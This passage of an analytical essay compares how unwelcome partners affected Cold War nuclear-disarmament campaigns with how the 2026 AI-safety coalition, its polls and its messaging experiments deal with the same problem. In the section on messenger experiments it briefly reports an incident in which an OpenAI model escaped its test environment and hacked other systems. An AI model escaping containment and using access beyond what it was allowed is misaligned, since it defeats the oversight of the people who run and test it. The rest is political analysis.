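Russell's allies were less relaxed than he was about working with communists. In October 1955, he agreed to speak at a London meeting organised by the British Peace Committee, an affiliate of the World Peace Council. Lord Boyd Orr, a nutritionist and fellow campaigner who was sponsoring the event, wrote that he had not known communists were involved. He said he would go on sponsoring Russell "but not for any communist organisation". Russell answered that he would state his opposition to communism from the platform, and he did. He kept Boyd Orr's goodwill, but Boyd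 Orr had known his views for years, and a newer supporter might have been harder to reassure.

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, the scientists' warning about nuclear war that Russell published in July 1955, gives something closer to a count of the problems a discredited partner causes. Russell wanted signatures from both sides of the Cold War and negotiated the wording with Joliot-Curie and his British contact, the physicist Eric Burhop. He added a paragraph welcoming an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, a policy he had repeatedly opposed, "to conciliate Communist opinion". Hermann Muller, an American geneticist, signed only after Russell let him record his reservations in a footnote.

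In April, Russell had sent the draft to Einstein and seventeen others. Three eminent scientists refused to sign, giving the involvement of communists as a reason. Harold Urey, an American chemist, objected to including communists from democratic countries. Manne Siegbahn, a Swedish physicist, wrote that the Eastern side had misused peace resolutions for propaganda. Otto Hahn, the German chemist who had helped discover nuclear fission, feared that being associated with communists would harm a declaration he was preparing with the physicist Max Born. Born had similar worries but was willing to sign, and Russell seems to have mistaken his letter for a refusal.

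Hahn still believed in the danger. Six days after Russell's press conference, he and Born published a very similar warning. Its eighteen original sponsors were all scientists with a strong Western orientation. Leopold Infeld, a Polish physicist, had advised Born that the West needed a statement without known communists among its signers, although Infeld himself signed Russell's. Russell's partner therefore lost him some valuable signatures, but the public heard two warnings in a week.

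Russell's partner gave him access to scientists whom the Western declaration left out. In 1957 the follow-up conference met at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the participants included three Soviet scientists, a Chinese scientist and a Pole. Russell was trying to change the minds of two opposing governments, so a list of scientists from only one side would have been of little use. A campaign aimed at a single parliament would gain much less from the same partner and might lose as much.

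Pugwash also had trouble with its funder. Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who hosted the conference, made pro-Soviet statements and suggested that the scientists endorse Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's 1959 disarmament proposal. Russell and his collaborator Joseph Rotblat refused. Eaton embarrassed them again the following year by accepting the Lenin Peace Prize, but by then the organisers had limited his influence. They had been just as careful with Burhop, who did much of the preparatory work and attended the conference but was not on the official list of participants.

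### SANE's exclusions in 1960

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) faced the same problem among its own members. The magazine editor Norman Cousins and other American campaigners founded it in 1957. It repeatedly turned down approaches from the World Peace Council, but anyone could volunteer for a local group.

Nearly 20,000 people attended SANE's rally at Madison Square Garden in New York on 19 May 1960, according to Light's *Biggest peace rally in decade in New York* (1960), a report in a left-wing weekly. Six days earlier, senators had held a hearing on allegations that communists had planned the rally, according to the catalogue record of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement* (1960). Senator Thomas Dodd led the inquiry. Henry Abrams, one of the rally's main organisers, refused to answer the subcommittee's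 questions. He also declined to tell Cousins whether he was a communist, and Cousins then removed him.

SANE then barred communists from membership, along with anyone "not free to apply the same standards of independent criticism" to other countries as to the United States. Cousins defended the second rule in The Harvard Crimson's *Back SANE Against Eastland*. In November 1960 the national committee ended the charters of its New York groups, which had just filled Madison Square Garden, and replaced them with neighbourhood committees. Every member of the old groups, communist or not, had to decide whether to join again.

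It is much less clear how many people SANE lost. The Crimson reports that 24 witnesses testified to the senators in secret. Nine of them were chairmen of local New York groups who invoked their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination when asked about communism. That figure doesn't show how many members were communists or how many left. SANE's own inquiry found that some members had communist affiliations, according to EBSCO, a publisher of reference articles. Another EBSCO article says the organisation lost prominent members after the Dodd hearings. The Crimson's report of charter closures and EBSCO's mention of prominent departures don't show how many ordinary members left.

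SANE lost some people because it excluded them and others because they objected to the exclusions. A coalition considering cutting ties with an unpopular partner can easily overlook the second group. Linus Pauling, the American chemist and Nobel laureate, expressed their view when he argued for mobilising "the broadest possible constituency" against the arms race (quoted in Bone). Anyone who joined SANE on that understanding would have found the new rule hard to accept, and people who had built the New York groups from nothing had a further grievance.

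The exclusions did not end the accusations either. Early in 1961, months after SANE had closed the New York groups, Senator James Eastland publicly accused it of being infiltrated by communists. The historian H. Stuart Hughes, a sponsor of SANE, told the Crimson that Eastland wanted to discredit the whole peace movement. In December 1962 the House Committee on Un-American Activities held hearings on communist infiltration of Women Strike for Peace. Its founder, Dagmar Wilson, told the committee that she would not try to keep communists out, and her organisation survived the hearings.

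Exclusion may still have protected SANE's access to officials. Cousins carried messages between President Kennedy and Khrushchev before the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and an administration would have found it harder to use him if his organisation had been fighting the Senate over communists. But Cousins was also a well-known editor with contacts of his own, so it is unclear whether the 1960 purge made the difference.

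### Independence of both blocs

Twenty years later, another generation of campaigners tried to settle the question at the start. In April 1980 the historian E. P. Thompson and others launched an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament (END). They blamed governments on both sides for the arms race and wanted to free all of Europe from nuclear weapons. They wrote that people must learn to be loyal "not to 'East' or 'West,' but to each other" (quoted in Wittner 2015, *Détente from Below*). Most Western peace groups in the 1980s called themselves non-aligned, meaning that they opposed both sides' nuclear weapons (Burke 2004, *European Nuclear Disarmament*).

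Because it was independent, END won supporters whom the World Peace Council could never have reached. Official peace committees in Eastern Europe had repeated the Soviet line for so long that, in Wittner's account, most of the public dismissed all talk of peace and disarmament as Soviet propaganda. This is the clearest case in the history of nuclear disarmament of a messenger discrediting a subject with its audience, though East Europeans also had strong reasons to put political freedom first.

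Charter 77, a Czechoslovak human rights group, shared that suspicion. Its leaders argued that peace campaigners also had to fight for political freedom, and they accepted that the Western campaign wanted both only after long talks with END and its Dutch partner, the Interchurch Peace Council. In 1984 Charter 77 wrote to END's annual convention that "your hopes are our hopes". Independent groups also formed in East Germany, Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union, some of them inspired by the Western movement. A Moscow group that called for trust between the superpowers had some 2,000 supporters in about a dozen cities by late 1983. These groups were far smaller than the hundreds of millions of supporters the Stockholm organisers had claimed, but their members risked arrest.

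Communist governments retaliated against END's independence, and its new partners in the East, who had far less protection than Thompson, suffered most. East Germany stopped its activists from attending END's 1983 convention, barred the Dutch council's general secretary from returning and arrested large numbers of campaigners. Hungarian police shut down an international peace camp that July. Western campaigners publicised the arrests, and Wittner thinks their protests sometimes restrained governments that wanted to look peaceful.

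Burke finds that many Western peace organisations were also sceptical of END's approach or even hostile to it. Some groups that supported the appeal doubted the value of talking to dissidents. END maintained relations with communist governments too, so its members argued over how to divide their effort between official bodies and the people those bodies were persecuting. Campaigning against missiles at home conflicted with the work in the East, and in Britain END acted mainly as a pressure group on the much larger Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND).

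Western protesters declared their independence, but opponents still alleged Soviet control. The Soviet Union actively encouraged the protests because it wanted to prevent NATO from deploying new missiles. The Wilson Center's *Whither Pax Atomica?* explains that this encouragement made it easier for Western governments to dismiss the protesters' work as Soviet-sponsored propaganda. Even a campaign that refuses a partner's money and platform can't prevent the partner from publicly supporting it.

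On a 1982 peace march from Stockholm to Minsk, Scandinavian women refused the Soviet Peace Committee's request to continue to Vienna, but the committee's affiliates and the World Peace Council joined the march in Moscow anyway. One Hungarian activist thought their participation tarnished the march. However, two Western activists used the march to meet Moscow's independent peace group and learn about its work, which was one of the contacts European Nuclear Disarmament (END) wanted.

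### The physicians' Nobel Peace Prize

Unlike END, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War shared its leadership with a Soviet insider. Two cardiologists, the American Bernard Lown and the Russian Yevgeny Chazov, led the group, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Critics pointed out that Chazov sat on the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party. He had also signed a 1973 letter attacking Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist who won the Peace Prize in 1975. Leading Christian Democrats in West Germany urged the Nobel committee to withdraw the 1985 award, but it refused.

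The Christian Democrats had backed NATO's new missiles, so their protest is weak evidence that the physicians lost supporters. It does show that a partner's past conduct on a separate matter can dominate the news on the day a campaign gets its greatest publicity. But Chazov's position also helped American doctors discuss nuclear war on Soviet television in 1982, which a Soviet dissident could not have arranged.

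### Whether war and governments did the damage

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, three months after the launch of the Stockholm Appeal, and Western peace campaigns shrank in the years that followed. The war could explain the decline even if the Council played no part, and so could governments' treatment of campaigners as disloyal. According to Bone's summary, Wittner's *One World or None* gives several causes: the war weakened what little influence campaigners had on Western governments, a campaign that ran largely on fear was hard to sustain, and communist-aligned and independent groups had bad relations.

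The timing of the later revivals favours the rival explanation. Protest picked up again after the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll in March 1954, while the World Peace Council was still active. The movement was dormant again by the early 1970s. Wittner (2003), in *The Forgotten Years of the World Nuclear Disarmament Movement, 1975–78*, traces its next recovery to the end of the Vietnam War, growing fear of nuclear power, a United Nations session on disarmament and worsening relations between the superpowers. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Western Europe. About five million people joined demonstrations in the autumn of 1983, and CND's national membership reached 100,000 by early 1985. END's independence is not a good explanation for growth on that scale.

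The World Peace Council's decline after 1956 is harder to explain by war or government hostility alone. That year Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes and Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. The Council refused to condemn the invasion. Western communist parties lost waves of members, and the Council became marginal in many countries. Many people who left it became core supporters of the new independent groups, including CND. Fear of the bomb had not fallen, yet the Council shrank while the independent groups grew in the same countries. Governments did treat the Council more harshly, but they had also done so before 1956. The Soviet Union's conduct and the Council's response to it had changed.

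Events therefore seem to have largely determined how many people campaigned, while a partner's reputation had more influence on which organisation they chose and whom they would sign alongside. The two also worked together. The Korean War hurt the Council more than it had to because the Council took North Korea's side, which illustrates how a coalition also takes on the risk of what its partner does later. Hostile officials could more easily accuse independent campaigners because the Soviet Union really was trying to influence them.

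### Group cues and the nuclear ban treaty

A modern experiment can separate the effect of a cue from the effect of events, though this one tests a different kind of cue. In 2017 a majority of the world's governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the United States opposed. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) tested whether the US government's criticisms, or a cue about a social group's opposition, would turn Americans against the treaty. The preregistered study surveyed 1,219 people in August 2019.

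A control group saw no criticism. Three groups saw reasons the government had given for rejecting the treaty, and a fifth saw the group cue. In *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the analysis and found no coding errors that undermined it. They reported these changes in the share of people who wanted the United States to join.

| Message against the treaty | Change in support (percentage points) | Standard error |
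|---|---|---|
| Group cue | −10.4 | 4.5 |
| Security: nuclear weapons protect the country from other nuclear powers | −17.0 | 4.5 |
| Norms: the treaty would undermine the existing non-proliferation treaty | −8.4 | 4.4 |
| Institutions: the treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 | 4.5 |

With a margin of error of about twice the standard error, the true effect of the group cue could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 points. The estimate fell to 8.0 points when Daarstad and colleagues classified independents differently. In the control group, 72 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men supported joining, or roughly two-thirds overall, so an effect of about 10 points means the group cue turned away about one supporter in six.

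Women reacted to it much more than men did, with a fall of 17.6 points compared with 4.2. Daarstad and colleagues looked for this difference only after the experiment, and the original team had not predicted it, so it needs retesting. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2023), in *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, accept the reanalysis but wonder whether the effects would be the same since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and its nuclear threats.

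Americans' support for one treaty fell, but none of the messages had much effect on their wider opposition to nuclear weapons. Similarly, Hahn refused to sign Russell's manifesto but then published his own warning. The experiment adds to the earlier evidence that support for a remedy is easier to weaken than belief in the danger.

The experiment is a less direct guide to the effect of a discredited partner. Respondents learned that others opposed the treaty, but none read that a disliked organisation supported it. Western campaigners in 1950, by contrast, learned that a government they distrusted favoured a ban. The nearest match to SANE's situation is the government's own criticism of the treaty, and its effect depended a good deal on the reasons given. The institutional argument reduced support the most. It resembles Western governments' objection to the Stockholm Appeal, that a ban without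 inspection would not work. A campaign can answer that objection by designing a better remedy, whoever its partners are.

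## Mapping supporters and possible allies in AI safety

Cold War campaigners argued mostly about one kind of partner, groups that followed the Soviet line. AI campaigners have many more possible partners, who disagree about what the danger is and about each other. The table lists the main groups that wanted some restraint on AI as of December 2026. It draws largely on two accounts from spring 2026, Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* and Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. The entries describe tendencies, since every group has dissenters. "Superintelligence" means AI that outperforms people at almost everything.

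| Group | Mostly wants | Tends to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers and their funders | A pause or strict safeguards for the most powerful systems | Speakers who turn the issue into a general case against big technology firms |
| Populist left | A ban on superintelligence, a halt to data-centre building, a share of the profits | AI companies, and safety groups that seem close to them |
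| Populist right | Protection for children and state laws, and no American AI technology for China | Technology executives, the Chinese government |
| Unions | Control over how employers use AI | Employers, and claims that AI is about to become all-powerful |
| Religious groups | Limits on machines that imitate or surpass people | Technology firms' ambitions |
| Child-safety groups | Rules for chatbots and social media | Companies, including some that offer money |
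| Opponents of data centres | No data centre nearby, lower electricity bills | Developers and their promises |
| AI companies that back some regulation | Rules that also bind their rivals | Less careful competitors |

### Safety researchers and their funders

In the early 2000s the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic. For most of the time since, people who shared his fear tried mainly to persuade experts and officials rather than the public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this work over the past decade. Two of the most influential were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype. Both also invested early in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and that overlap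 is a source of several of the movement's disputes over trust.

The AI safety movement now wants a mass audience and mostly relies on other people's. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of a science show run by Hank Green, who told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us. Safety groups have therefore already accepted messengers who don't share their belief, though their supporters hardly detest Green.

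The movement is small. About 200 people joined a protest in San Francisco on 21 March 2026, which Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in US history. Earlier protests had drawn closer to 25. The San Francisco protest's head organiser, Michaël Trazzi, chose a narrow demand, that each company pause if the others did, because he hoped the companies' own employees would support it.

### The populist left, unions and opponents of data centres

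On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to data-centre construction until Congress passed a law to make AI safe, share out its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. Sanders talked at length about threats to human survival when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez did not. Transformer notes that she used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs, and expects her to succeed Sanders as the leader of left-wing populism. A safety group that allies itself with the movement through Sanders could find that his successor cares much less about catastrophe.

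Unions tend to see AI as the latest form of automation and workplace surveillance. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter on technology and labour, told Understanding AI that even the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, would struggle to say what AI policy the movement wants. Unions have done better in contract talks. After the 2023 Hollywood strikes, actors won control over digital replicas of themselves, and studios agreed not to replace writers with AI. Some unions have also backed safety laws. The actors' union endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

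Opponents of data centres win more often than anyone else on the list. In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000), and more than a hundred spoke against a proposed data centre. The developer later withdrew. Nationally, more than 25 projects were cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, according to an analysis by Heatmap, an energy news outlet. The campaigners come from across the political spectrum, but many want only to keep a data centre out of their town and may stop campaigning once they succeed.

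Data centres' water use is a likely source of friction. Almost two-thirds of the Howell speakers raised it, but some safety advocates and Understanding AI think fears about it are greatly exaggerated. A safety researcher at a joint rally may offend the hosts by disputing those fears, or lose the respect of colleagues by keeping quiet.

### The populist right and religious groups

The populist right showed its strength in 2025, after Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into President Trump's main budget bill. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how the strategist Steve Bannon, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Senator Josh Hawley attacked the ban alongside left-wing Democrats. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter that supported Trump's aim of American dominance in AI but refused to give up their power to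 protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher, objected that the ban would undo a new state law protecting children.

These Republicans were resisting one of their own president's policies, and they aimed their anger at the technology executives around him. A safety campaign that approached them with an AI company's chief executive as its messenger would be relying on the kind of person they were already fighting.

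Religious objections overlap with this. Joe Allen, who works with Bannon on his podcast, told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind is among the "most blasphemous endeavors". But in May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House asking for AI to accelerate "responsibly" and saying they did not want it to slow down. A coalition that lists "faith groups" as supporters of a pause would misdescribe some of them.

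### Child-safety groups and AI companies

Parents whose children died after using chatbots are among the best-known advocates of regulation. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide, wants Congress to protect children from both AI and social media. In *Scoop*, an Axios report (Curi, 2026), she said that she and other parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media. Garcia worries that lawmakers will use her cause as a bargaining chip, and a coalition could do the same if it traded her priorities for its own.

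Some AI companies support limited restraint. NPR reported that leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026. Earlier that year, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every other company took part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong safeguards before less careful competitors do.

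The industry is also the best-funded opponent of regulation. In August 2025 a group that included Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman pledged $200 million to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, to target politicians sceptical of AI. People who hear OpenAI's chief executive call for caution may also know that its co-founder is funding campaigns against these politicians.

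Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in these messengers, the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot.

### What the polls show by party

In the same Quinnipiac survey, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI developers, even if the standards slowed development. When asked to choose, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent more about AI agents acting on their own. Many potential supporters therefore worry more about misuse than about the autonomous AI that safety researchers mostly warn about.

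AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research centre, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and found that about two-thirds thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, and *Trump and AI* (2026) covers one of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. The table compares their results by party.

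| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | – | 54% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 15% | 40% |

The parties are 24 points apart on whether the risks are very serious but only 7 points apart on whether safety should come first. The second question is easy to agree with because it mentions no trade-off. Agreement shrinks when pollsters name a trade-off that matters to one party. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce the risk. Trump's voters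 were especially keen to keep the lead over China.

Neither party yet has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's members thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, according to the Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026; Linley Sanders, the journalist, not the senator). *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll earlier that month gave Republicans a small edge. A politician from either party would thus bring a coalition little existing credibility on AI, but their party would not yet mark the coalition as partisan as clearly as a climate campaigner's party does.

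Wide agreement doesn't mean people care enough to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The survey predates the warnings of September 2026, so concern may have risen since.

### Whether opinion has followed party leaders

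According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. Sanders has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, while Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. If voters were simply following their leaders, conservatives would be expected to have become less worried, but their concern has barely changed.

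Most of the political gap in concern about AI may be recent. An October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on it. In March 2026, YouGov found Democrats 9 points more likely than Republicans to worry about some technology ending the human race, and by September it found liberals 17 points ahead of conservatives in concern about AI. But these polls asked different questions, and YouGov compared parties in March and ideologies in September, so they are only suggestive evidence that the gap is recent.

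Sanders may have persuaded some liberals, but Trump may have moved more of them by taking the other side, as he did with the COVID-19 vaccine. Liberals also had other reasons to worry. AI improved quickly over those three years and caused alarming security incidents, and its best-known executives became friendlier with Trump. It is too early to test the effect of Sanders's bill. He said on 15 September that he would introduce it the following week, so the September polls came out just before it or days after.

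The flat line among conservatives could mean that Trump had no influence on them, or that he held down a rise that events would otherwise have caused. The *Trump and AI* poll suggests one reason his influence has been weak so far. Among Republicans, 77 per cent approved of his performance as president but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy, with 42 per cent unsure. Only 42 per cent thought that he put innovation before safety, and the rest thought the opposite or weren't sure. Many Republicans did not know his position, so they can't have been following it.

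That could change quickly. In the climate case, Republican opinion shifted as party leaders' messages became more frequent. A loud dispute between Trump and Sanders over AI could likewise lead Republicans to take their party's side. This is less likely while Bannon and Hawley keep attacking the industry from the right, because Republicans hear some of their own leaders agree with Sanders.

### The declaration and the assembly

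The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has made the main attempt to unite these groups. In March 2026 it published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose 33 principles include keeping humans in charge of AI, preserving people's liberty and agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. The Philadelphia Inquirer lists Bannon, Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck among the endorsers, along with unions and a conservative think tank. A signer could accept all of those principles without believing that AI might cause extinction, and the Inquirer notes that the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

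On 15 September the institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The speakers Curi named in advance ranged from Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, to Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. San Francisco's Catholic archbishop, Salvatore Cordileone, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals were both on the programme. The speakers also included Garcia, who represented bereaved parents, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety.

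Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. He also called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing", which was likely to annoy the Republicans the event was trying to reach. Bannon spoke next. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that both men attacked the technology industry's power but disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut off all Chinese access to American AI before regulating AI at home.

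The press reports mention nobody who refused to appear, withdrew an endorsement or left an organisation because of Bannon or Sanders. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium and Trump called the companies' warnings exaggerated, but neither had been an ally. Curi and NPR published their reports before the event or on the same day, so they would have missed later losses, such as a union member cancelling a donation the following week. They would also have missed a group that quietly declined an invitation. The reports mention no before-and-after survey of the institute's supporters, which might have found some of these losses.

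### Departures and disputes over money

In the clearest recorded loss of allies, some child-safety groups quit the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition after learning that OpenAI was funding it, Transformer reported in spring 2026, without giving a number. Because they learned of the money after joining, they may have objected to the surprise as much as to OpenAI. Not all child advocates reject company money, though. In the same period Common Sense Media, a large child-advocacy group, asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for $10 million a year to pay for a new institute on children and AI safety.

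The groups that left had no evident reason to think chatbots were any safer than before. The coalition lost allies when they left, much as Russell lost some of his signatories because of communist involvement, but no one has shown that their departure changed what the public believed.

Anthropic's election spending caused a different dispute. In March 2026 Nida Allam, a congressional candidate in North Carolina endorsed by Sanders, narrowly lost a Democratic primary to Representative Valerie Foushee. Foushee's backers included a super PAC led by Brad Carson, a prominent AI safety advocate. A reader who writes a newsletter on data-centre politics commented beneath Transformer's article that well-informed progressives would be sceptical of Anthropic "forever" for helping to defeat Allam. The reader also reported knowing "plenty of progressives" who had liked Alex Bores, a New York candidate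 known for his work on AI safety, while OpenAI was spending against him. According to the reader, they felt neutral about him once Anthropic began to fund him.

One reader's acquaintances are weak evidence, and Bores's later defeat doesn't show that Anthropic's money lost him votes. Still, the reaction is reasonable. A progressive who sees OpenAI pay to stop a candidate has good reason to think he would restrain the industry. If another AI company then pays to elect him, that reason looks weaker, even though his policies are the same.

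### Charges of closeness and marketing

Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir has accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development", and contrasted them with people committed to a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety advocate and former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that many in the movement risk being too close to the AI companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt those companies. The industry's super PACs, by contrast, call safety advocates "doomers" who would hold back American progress and promote rules that favour Anthropic. Both attacks rest on the investments by Moskovitz and Tallinn, and both would be stronger if a coalition appeared with Anthropic's executives.

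Many critics go further and treat the warnings as advertising. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reported that Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described chief executives' talk of doom as "part fundraising" and "part justifying their existence". The investor Roger McNamee told Woolf that companies began talking about the probability of doom because they needed to raise trillions of dollars and make their product look revolutionary. The suspicion also harms messengers who have nothing to sell. Merchant said that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left", some of whom think the industry exaggerates what AI can do.

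These critics think a company head would talk of catastrophe whether or not there was a danger, so they don't count the warning as evidence. Axios also allows that the executives could be honest. A company that asks for limits on its own work gives somewhat better evidence than one that only describes how powerful its product is, because the limits would cost it money. But critics can answer that industry-wide limits protect the companies already in the lead.

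An unwelcome partner can also put off existing safety supporters. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes that AI could destroy humanity, went to a protest in Britain on 28 February 2026 organised by the safety group Pause AI and a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug. He wrote afterwards that it had felt like a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", which he did not want to support. He thought that groups with deep disagreements should still be able to cooperate, but doubted that Pull the Plug was doing so. This is the closest documented case to a coalition losing a supporter because of a partner. Hazelden still believed in the risk but was less willing to march, and he objected more to Pull the Plug's speeches than to any one person.

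The larger partners can also change the coalition's priorities. Transformer cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who observes that environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies than people worried about catastrophe and will win when the two sides' aims conflict.

### Experiments on messengers and framing

The research firm Engagious came closest to testing messengers of severe AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who recorded their reactions on dials as they listened. In the first round, the script argued that catastrophe was plausible because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei had all warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

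In the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives' warnings with an account of a real event, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Both sides found the danger much more believable. Participants in the first round had also supported six specific safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the executives' warnings may not have been needed to win support for those policies.

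Engagious ran the second round weeks after the first, rewrote other parts of the script, and did not randomly assign people to a version. The report gives no scores for individual messages. The results suggest trying real incidents in place of company heads, especially with conservatives, but they can't show how much naming company heads hurt the message or whether it made anyone who was already worried less worried.

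The largest randomised study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), tested arguments about jobs in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation, while a control group read none. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

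Battiston and colleagues also measured whether people acted, by offering them three petitions and a link to sign their chosen one on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by about 3 points, even though the balanced one had increased demand for intervention. Almost 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did. A coalition that asks its supporters whether they would stay after a controversial announcement should expect a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

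People who started out negative about the technology responded more to the optimistic statement, and people who started out positive responded more to the pessimistic one. This suggests that an argument can move people already worried about the technology even when it contradicts their view. The researchers did not test how people respond to hearing their own view from someone they dislike, since the statements carried no politician's name.

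Trippenbach and colleagues tested themes with 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. All four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes AI safety, or for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have a practical interest in what works but no obvious reason to play down extinction. They suggest that people already in the safety movement are unusual because early warnings of mortal danger did move them. If so, a campaign that switches to jobs to attract the public may lose the interest of its longest-standing supporters, though the study did not measure this.

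*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is a survey of people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group and everyone heard the same speakers, so the survey shows only that familiar listeners had less room or less reason to change their estimates.

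Another online experiment did vary whether a scientist or a journalist delivered a message about AI, which made minimal difference. The message was about AI's effect on the environment, though, and few people detest scientists or journalists as a class the way Democrats detested Trump in 2020.

None of these studies measured how people already worried about severe AI risk respond when someone they dislike starts warning about it too. The vaccine experiments remain the closest estimate of any loss of support. They may overstate the loss for AI, because party leaders are less clearly divided on AI than they were on COVID-19 in October 2020, but no one has yet collected the data to check.

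## Testing a messenger and weighing gains against losses

A coalition can test its own messenger before it announces anything by running a survey experiment like the ones on vaccines, using its own text. It needs to survey both its current supporters and the new constituency, because the same name can repel one group and attract the other.

### Designing the test

In each group, the survey software randomly gives people one of four versions:

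- no text, as a control;
- the campaign's text with no name attached;
- the same text from a messenger whom supporters already accept;
- the same text from the unwelcome messenger.

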